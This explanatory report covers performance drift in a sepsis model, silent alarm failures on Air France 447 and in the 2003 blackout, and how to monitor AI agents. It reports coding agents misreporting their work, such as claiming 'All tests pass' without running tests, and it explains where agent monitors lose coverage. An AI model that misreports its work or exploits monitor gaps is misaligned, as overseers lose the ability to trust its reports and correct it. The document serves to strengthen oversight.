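*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

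Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan attributed part of the gap to different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had identified it from billing codes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a result similar to Michigan's, 0.65.

This can happen without drift. If the model performed about equally badly throughout those months, a chart that used the first month as its reference would have shown a reassuringly flat line. A reference is useful only if someone checked that performance was acceptable when they set it.

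Drift became a concern when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each hospital system's first case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the false alerts to changes in patient demographics during the pandemic. They add that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis also changed, so their account includes both input drift and concept drift.

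It is plausible that the alerts had become less accurate, but the counts can't confirm it. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the missing patients had all been without alerts, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, some of which may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They note that even accurate alerts might have been a poor fit for the hospitals' responses, which were built around bacterial sepsis. Pausing the alerts was reasonable even without knowing the cause, since the staff could not keep up with them.

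Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, much better than the first version's. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's setting.

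The alerts may also affect the data used to check them. The study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the model appear more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

### Monitoring medical AI in 2025 and 2026

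US regulators have moved toward continuous monitoring, so far mainly through recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that developers of AI-enabled devices have a plan to monitor them after release. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that such a plan would describe how the company will detect changes in performance, watch for causes such as shifts in the inputs, and deliver corrections. Later in 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request stressed continuous monitoring, whereas most earlier FDA guidance on real-world evidence concerned one-time studies.

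*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests recording the characteristics of the input images when a hospital accepts a model and watching for drift from that baseline. To check accuracy, it suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report. The report is available quickly, but a radiologist who has seen the model's output may repeat its mistakes, so the two can agree when both are wrong.

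It is less clear how common such monitoring is in practice. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, found few recent reports of it in use. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original Epic model, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues. Published results give little reason to assume that these organizations checked the model locally and found it good enough, though some may have.

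### What the chart should show

The main line should be the success rate on checked cases, with a fixed reference from a period when someone confirmed that performance was acceptable. Around the reference, the chart should shade the range that chance would produce. For a reference rate p and n checked cases, that is roughly

p ± 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a reference of 95%, the range is 93.6% to 96.4% for 1,000 cases and 90.6% to 99.4% for 100. A week at 93% is therefore a warning if the team checked 1,000 cases but unremarkable if it checked 100. Under each point, the display should show how many cases the team checked and how it chose them, because switching from random cases to complaints would lower the line even if the system had not changed.

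Vertical lines on the performance chart should mark every model, prompt and software update, as well as outside changes such as a new return policy or a replaced scanner. A drop just after a line suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, especially when several changes overlap, as they did in the Anthropic incidents.

The chart should mark its newest points as provisional until most errors have had time to surface. If 10% of refunds are wrong but only half of the errors surface within two weeks, the newest points will show about 95% success when the true figure is 90%. Without the mark, a declining system can seem to have recovered recently.

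When the line leaves the shaded range, the team can work out which kind of drift has occurred. The team should first rerun a saved set of old cases, several times each if the system's answers vary. If the system now does worse on them, it has changed. If it doesn't, the team can recalculate the current success rate with the reference period's mix of cases. If the drop disappears, the inputs have changed. If it remains, the right answers have probably changed, and the saved cases need new answers too.

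## Showing when data are invalid or the monitor has stopped

Performance charts and alarms work only while they receive valid data. When the data stop, many displays go silent or keep showing the last value, and either can look like normal operation. This happened to the crew of an Air France airliner in 2009 and the operators of an Ohio power grid in 2003.

### Air France flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, for about a minute. The engines and controls worked normally throughout.

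The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The less experienced one was flying. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months later. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives this sequence:

| Time | Cockpit indications | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The left airspeed display drops from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
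| 2:10:16 | Messages list the functions that have stopped working | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed becomes valid again, at 223 knots | The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds | Neither copilot mentions it. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
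| 2:11:45 | All airspeeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | The captain has just returned |
| about 2:12:17 | Airspeeds become valid and the stall warning restarts | The pilot flying has lowered the nose |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. It then loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

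The flight control computers compare three airspeed measurements and normally use the middle one. They reject a value that differs too much from the other two, and they also react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second. That night the checks worked, and the computers switched to a mode without the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling.

The crew received no message that the airspeeds were inconsistent. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the protections. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

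A message about inconsistent airspeeds might have helped mainly by directing the copilots to the right procedure. Both noticed within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives safe pitch and thrust settings. BEA recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning.

### The stall warning that stopped during the stall

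The A330's computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This rule prevented false warnings, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. But the stall warning depended on the angle of attack, so it stopped when the computers treated that data as invalid. Its silence could therefore mean either that the wing was not stalled or that the computers had no valid data.

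During the stall, this reversed the pilot's feedback. Raising the nose made the measured speed fall below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. Lowering the nose, which was correct, brought the speed back above 60 knots and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded to the warning by raising the nose again.

The reversal probably did not cause the crash. BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to recover when the captain returned, at about the time the long warning stopped. The same rule may have done more harm at the beginning. The first warnings should have lasted several seconds, but some measured speeds briefly fell below 60 knots and cut them short. BEA thinks such brief warnings may have made the later one less believable.

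It is harder to explain why nobody mentioned a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. The copilots may not have registered it. Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. In AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012), the head of BEA's human factors group suggests that the stressed pilots may have been too absorbed in visual information to process the sound. The display showed no specific visual counterpart to the warning at that point, because the stall-speed marker had disappeared along with the valid airspeeds.

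The pilot flying may also have heard the warning and disbelieved it. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer, had vanished and reappeared several times. When the long warning began, the bars indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute and a slightly higher nose. The recorders did not store the bars' position, so BEA had to calculate it, and BEA could not establish whether the pilot followed them. But BEA notes that their reappearance would have made them look trustworthy, since a pilot who sees a display remove bad guidance can infer that any guidance it shows is good.

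### Training and crew coordination

The copilots had never practiced flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their simulator exercise for unreliable airspeed was set shortly after takeoff and triggered no alarms. The captain had left without clearly saying who was in charge. The copilots then failed to tell each other what they were trying to do, and the one not flying asked for a descent without naming a pitch or an altitude.

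To find out whether another crew would have done the same, BEA compared 17 similar events. Crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the situation. So the confusing display was a problem for crews in general. But none of the earlier events had led to a significant departure from the flight path. On flight 447, the data were bad for about a minute, and the pilots' control inputs led to a stall.

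BEA also argued that only a direct readout of the angle of attack would let a crew quickly recognize such a situation. *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that on July 29, 2011, BEA asked regulators to evaluate whether to require one. A year later, BEA's final report listed changes including different Pitot probes and new training, but no such indicator. An indicator would also have needed its own rule for low speeds, because if it had blanked below 60 knots, it would have disappeared whenever the warning did.

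### Radio silence over the Atlantic

For a similar reason, nobody on the ground recognized the crash for hours. The Brazilian controllers last spoke to the crew at 1:35. They should have heard from the aircraft again at about 2:20, but long-distance radio often failed in that area, so they took the silence as normal. Each control center also expected another one to raise the alarm. The first emergency message went out at 8:22, six hours after the missed call.

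The control center in Dakar, Senegal, was trying out a better system, which received automatic position reports about every 15 minutes and warned the controller if one was more than three minutes late. Flight 447 tried three times to connect but failed, because a formatting error had kept its flight plan out of the system. Since the flight had never connected, the system could not warn the controller that its reports were missing. To detect missing signals, a monitor therefore needs a list, from another source, of everything that should be sending them.

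### The alarm system that failed in Ohio

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, on lines run by the utility FirstEnergy. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon in the company's control room:

| Time | Lines and computers | People |
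|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm reaches the operators |
| 14:32 | – | A neighboring utility phones about that line, and an operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Automatic pages reach the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
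| 15:05 | A first major line disconnects for good | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The main server restarts with its alarms still dead | The computer staff believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines disconnect for good | No alarms |
| 15:42 | – | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure spreads | – |

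FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of the alarm software itself. Most of the rest of the system kept collecting valid data, so the operators could have found the lost lines by searching through many screens, but they did not know they needed to. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

The operators also received calls from the neighboring utility, the regional grid coordinator and a nuclear plant. They judged these reports against their own outdated information and discounted them. An operator checked the actual state of the equipment only after the neighboring utility reported that a line had disconnected and stayed off.

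The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* explains that a programming error let two processes change the same data at the same time, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and it took about eight weeks to find. The manufacturer said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. Testing before installation was therefore unlikely to catch the error, but a check during operation could have shown within minutes that the alarms had stopped.

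The alarm failure was one of several causes. The first three lines touched overgrown trees while carrying less power than their limits. The regional coordinator's analysis software was not working properly either, and the Task Force found that FirstEnergy did not understand its own grid well enough. But the operators had almost two hours between the last alarm and the fourth line's failure, and for most of that time they did not know anything was wrong.

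### How much silence can tell a supervisor

In both cases, the people listening took silence to mean that nothing was wrong, when it actually gave them no information. A supervisor can reasonably rely on a quiet alarm only if they know it still works.

A long silence is sometimes a clue in itself. If alarms normally arrive at random at an average rate of r per minute, the chance of a working system staying silent for t minutes is

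chance of silence = e^(−rt)

If a plant averages one alarm every two minutes, the chance of ten minutes passing without one is only 0.7%, so a supervisor who sees no alarms for that long should suspect the alarm system. At an average of one alarm a day, the chance rises to 99.3%, and ten quiet minutes are almost no evidence of whether the system is working. The better a plant is at removing unnecessary alarms, the less its operators can learn from silence. An engineer quoted by The Register recommended suspecting any system that is "behaving abnormally well", but supervisors need a more definite indication.

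### A separate "unknown" state

The first step is to give every reading and alarm three possible states: normal, alarm and unknown. A reading becomes unknown when it is missing, too old or inconsistent with other readings, and the display should show which of these reasons applies. On flight 447, the crew would have received a message such as "stall warning unavailable: airspeed invalid" instead of silence.

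If an alarm is already active when its data become invalid, the display should keep it visible and mark it as based on old data. It should clear the alarm only when valid readings show that the condition has ended. A false alarm from a broken sensor would also persist, so the operator needs a way to silence the sound without removing the message.

The rule should also depend on the situation. An airspeed below 60 knots is normal when an airliner is taxiing and needs no stall warning. In cruise, the same reading means that either the measurement or the flight has gone badly wrong, so the display should never treat it as normal.

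Summaries should also show when data are missing. A group of readings should count as normal only if all the required ones are valid and within limits. If any is in alarm, the group is in alarm, and if none is in alarm but one is missing, the group is unknown. If two of 40 AI agents have stopped reporting and the rest are normal, the summary should read "38 normal, 2 unknown", because "0 alarms" would be true but would hide the two that stopped.

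An unknown state does not always deserve an alarm, and when one network fault cuts off many sensors, a single grouped message is enough.

### The age of each reading

The flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts would have been less convincing with "last measured 14:54" next to them. That time has to come from the measurement itself, because a clock in the display would have kept running, just as the chart paper kept moving.

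A designer can set the maximum age of a reading from how fast the quantity can change:

maximum age = distance to the alarm limit / fastest plausible change

Suppose a tank is 80% full, its alarm limit is 90%, and its level can rise by two percentage points a minute. Five minutes after a reading, the level could have reached the alarm limit, so the display should gray out the reading and mark the level unknown before then. Readings expire sooner as the tank fills, and one of 88% is valid for only one minute.

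A sensor can send the same wrong value every second with a new timestamp, so checking only the age of the data will not detect the fault. If the quantity normally fluctuates, the system can also check whether the reading has stopped changing.

### A test alarm every five minutes

A test alarm is an artificial fault that should produce a real alarm message. Suppose the system sends one every five minutes, and a separate device marks the monitor as failed after two misses in a row. If the monitor stops just after a successful test, it misses the next test five minutes later and the second one after ten. If it stops just before a test, the second miss comes after about five minutes. In general,

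longest blindness = number of misses × interval between tests

plus whatever time the device allows for a test alarm to arrive. Waiting for a second miss costs five minutes but avoids many false reports. If 1% of test alarms get lost for harmless reasons, independently of each other, the choices look like this:

| Misses before the monitor is marked as failed | Longest blindness | False reports of failure |
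|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | about 3 a day |
| 2 | 10 minutes | about one every five weeks |
| 3 | 15 minutes | about one every ten years |

Testing every minute and reporting a failure after two consecutive misses would shorten the longest undetected outage to two minutes, with a false report about once a week. Harmless misses tend to cluster, for example during a network delay, so false reports would probably be more frequent in practice.

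At FirstEnergy, the five-minute test would have exposed the failure by about 14:25, roughly 40 minutes before the first line disconnected for good. The operators would still have had to search their screens by hand, but they would have known to do so and might have taken the telephone calls more seriously.

The test has to follow the whole path of a real alarm, from the incoming reading to the supervisor's screen. Checking only that the program is running is not enough. When FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the server at 15:08, diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running, but the alarms were still frozen. The test result also has to reach the person who relies on the alarms. Bajaj lists alerts sent to the wrong team among the common operational failures of AI systems, and FirstEnergy's automatic pages had the same problem.

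Software can receive most of the tests, since a supervisor would soon tire of hearing 288 a day. One audible test per shift is enough to check the speaker. The device that detects the tests can also fail, so its "monitor working" light should stay on only while successful tests keep renewing it. The light then goes out if the device stops, and the display should explain that a dark light means "unknown".

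A test alarm shows that one alarm works, but it cannot reveal a fault that nobody has set an alarm for. In a composite case that Bajaj drew from several companies, an AI system's answers became longer, which slowed the service and used more storage. No alarm covered answer length, and the team found out three weeks later from support tickets.

### An independent channel

A second source of information helps only if the same event is unlikely to disable both. The A330 had three airspeed systems, but ice could block all their Pitot probes at once. Air France's training notes suggested better cross-checks for unreliable airspeed, including the ground speed and the altitude from GPS, which do not depend on those probes.

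FirstEnergy's operators judged phone reports against their display, but they should also have used those reports as an independent check on the display. It would help to require operators to check the equipment itself before dismissing an outside report that contradicts the display. If the caller is wrong, the operator has lost only a few minutes. When several callers report similar problems, the operator should suspect the display even if each report seems minor.

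### When an AI monitor times out, loses logs or is skipped

Software that monitors AI agents can fail in the same ways. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists monitoring that "stops without notice" as a failure and gives the example of building-control systems whose logs silently stop after an update.

Suppose a language model reviews runs by an online shop's refund agents and flags suspicious ones. Out of 1,000 runs in a day, it clears 950 and flags 10. It times out on 25 and receives incomplete logs for 10, and the remaining five never reach it. A display that counts only flags shows 10 suspicious runs out of 1,000. A better one shows 950 clear, 10 flagged and 40 unknown.

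The unknown runs may be more likely than average to be faulty. Long runs are more likely to exceed the reviewer's time limit, and an agent in trouble often takes more steps. If a fifth of the 25 timed-out runs are faulty, the first display hides five faulty runs, half as many as the monitor flagged.

Each kind of gap needs its own check:

| Failure | What a simple display shows | How to detect it |
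|---|---|---|
| The monitor times out | No flag | Record every review as clear, flagged or unfinished |
| Log entries are lost | A short, quiet run | Number the tool calls and compare the total with the tools' own records |
| The monitor is skipped | Nothing at all | Compare the list of reviewed runs with the payment service's list of refunds |

Numbering the calls is not enough to detect every lost log entry. If the log contains calls 17, 18 and 21, two are missing, but if it ends at 18, nobody can tell from the log whether there were more. Detecting skipped runs requires a separate record to compare against, like the list of expected flights that Dakar's software needed. That record has to come from a system that the agent cannot avoid using, such as the one that pays out the money.

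Small gaps in a monitor's coverage add up over a long task. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) calls even a monitor with 99% coverage "structurally inadequate" for agents that take hundreds or thousands of actions per task. This overstates the problem, because most unseen actions are harmless and the gaps in a real system are not random. One unmonitored tool might account for all of them, so a count of unseen actions for each tool is more useful than an overall coverage figure.

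Test alarms can also show whether the monitor has stopped. Every five minutes, the system can give the monitor the record of a made-up run in which an agent pays the same order repeatedly, using a test account so that no money moves. The fault should be obvious. If the monitor missed 5% of subtle test cases, two misses in a row would occur by chance more than four times a week, and supervisors could not tell whether the monitor had stopped or had misjudged the cases. Subtle cases are useful in a separate test of the monitor's accuracy.

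A monitor built on a language model may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, a problem that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says could lead to an endless chain of monitors. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) instead describes a monitor that uses only fixed rules to check code written by a language model. It targets errors such as a faulty join that pairs every row of one table with every row of another, so that two tables of 10,000 rows produce 100 million. The resulting table is valid and has plausible column names, but a rule that counts rows catches the error at once. The paper says no language model would notice this error in its own output. A model that counted the rows probably would, but the rule counts them every time. Rules miss new kinds of failure, so the two types of monitor work best together.

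The designer also has to decide what the agent may do while its monitor's state is unknown. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which an AI agent handled a simulated computer incident and needed approval before a destructive repair. The system blocked the repair when the approval was missing or out of date. The monitor never failed or timed out in the four runs, so the demonstration did not test how the system handles a broken monitor.

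The same principle can apply to a timeout, but blocking every action would halt the shop whenever the monitor stopped, and staff might then switch the monitor off. It makes more sense to hold only actions that are hard to undo. An agent could keep reading orders and drafting replies during an outage, while refunds wait in a queue. When the monitor returns, it should review the runs it missed before the display marks them as clear.

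## Checking AI agents through their logs and summaries

Even when the monitor is running and the logs are complete, a person often has to decide whether an AI agent did its job properly. Most people judge from the agent's trace, the record of its steps, tool calls and comments. The agent writes much of that record itself.

### What the supervisor sees and who writes it

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the display of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser. The display includes most of what current agents show users. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. While it works, the screen shows a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots of the browser. The system asks for approval before any action it can't reverse, and the agent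 finishes with a written answer. Coding agents have similar displays, with changed files and command output in place of most screenshots.

| Part of the display | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent writes it before acting |
| Descriptions and summaries of steps | The agent writes them as it works |
| Tool calls and results | The agent chooses each call, and the surrounding software records the call and its result |
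| Screenshots | The surrounding software takes them |
| Approval request | The software pauses the agent and shows what it wants to do |
| Final summary | The agent writes it at the end |

Automatically recorded log entries are better evidence than the agent's written summaries, although even a recorded "success" may not have been confirmed. Some agents display their reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what frontier models are doing.

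### How agents' reports differ from what they did

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what agents wrote with their recorded actions in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the median final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions.

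A report can reasonably leave out most actions, since a complete one would be as long as the log. Claims that no action supports are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no command to do so.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 agent claims by hand and found a supporting action in the log for only 36. The sample came from claims that simple matching rules could not place, and a claim can be true even if the log doesn't support it, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of agents' claims are false. A language model that judged the same 99 claims accepted 37 of the 63 that the human had rejected, which shows a risk in having AI do the checking.

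Reports also tend to drift toward the original plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, edits it and reads another file. If it reports that it read, edited and tested, all three reported steps appear in the plan in that order, but only two appear in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich would score this report as

3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3

where a positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was zero. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and the relationship held after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the three records. The measure is crude, because it sorts all actions into just six types and most reports contain only a few claims.

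A supervisor who reads only the report is therefore most likely to misunderstand the process when the agent has departed from its plan, so a display should make such departures easy to see. It need not sound an alarm for them, because developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code later if the agent had departed from its plan.

### Three studies of people checking a browser agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

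In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at the same time. The researchers counted how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
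| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser, which was on the same screen as the log, contained only two.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

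The counts overstate the agent's performance, since only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct. The study also had no group in which the agent worked alone, so it cannot show how many errors the participants prevented.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation design explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification design listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct:

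| Design | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process can include a badly executed step, such as visiting the right page and reading the wrong price. The flowchart shows little except the process, which may be why it did worst. The ranking is uncertain, though, because each design came with different tasks and the gap, calculated from the percentages, is only six judgments (15 of 23 against 9 of 23).

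The third study tested a combined interface that kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red X meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. The 12 new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

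| | Standard interface | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

An effect size of 1 means that two averages differ by one standard deviation. People found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. All three estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero.

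The small gain in accuracy is even less impressive than it looks, because the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The entire gain came from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected when using the standard interface.

The check marks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

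### Where programmers' checks broke down

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows in more detail how a person can check an agent's work and still miss an error. Each participant did six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, silently defective in two and visibly failing in two. When the code visibly failed, a comment described the problem, and the participant had to get the checks to pass before moving on.

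Participants' average confidence was about 4.2 out of 5 when they had fixed a silent defect and 4.0 when they had not, so confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether the code was right. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent produced a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| The extra check concerned a requirement of the task | 40 |
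| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, 28 in all.

Participants most often failed by running checks that weren't relevant to the error. In one task, the code that added up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge did not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Some participants asked the agent itself to check the code or write the tests, which saved effort but left them unsure what the tests covered.

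After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they got better at recognizing defects. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, a company that needs someone to review an agent's code should choose a good programmer over a frequent user of agents.

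A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result needs replication.

### A diagram of the trace

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) had better results with VibeTrace, a display that turns a coding agent's trace into a diagram in which each node is a recorded action. Failed actions are red, actions that took longer have larger nodes, and selecting a node shows its details. The researchers first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted the reliability of agents' own summaries, so the researchers based the diagram on recorded actions.

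Twenty people then answered ten multiple-choice questions about real traces. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error had occurred and what had caused it. Each person answered five with the diagram and five with an ordinary text log. With the diagram, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

This is a much clearer improvement than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, probably in part because the task was different. Participants knew from the questions what to look for, whereas people checking a browser agent had to decide whether anything was wrong. The diagram can mark a command that failed, but not one that ran without an error and did the wrong thing. A display like this should help most with diagnosis, once the supervisor knows or suspects that a run has failed.

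Even for diagnosis, someone has to interpret the red marks. One VibeTrace user asked an agent to compare two techniques and present the results on a web page, but the agent never produced the page. The diagram showed three failed actions. The first happened because a search service had temporarily limited the agent's requests, and it was harmless because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent lacked the tool to write files.

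### Approval fatigue

Reviewing a finished run comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, so people may watch the agent live instead. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to supervise a web agent on pages with manipulative designs, such as settings that assume the user's consent. Supervision helped avoid these traps, but it also narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load.

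Many systems pause to ask for approval. Claude Code, for example, has by default asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to think about some decisions, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

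Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). People refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

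These results supported a decision Anthropic was making about its own product, which now uses the automated check by default for most individual and team plans. The testers also had no project to protect, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous requests, so even much more careful users would probably miss many. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

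Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

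Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without close review.

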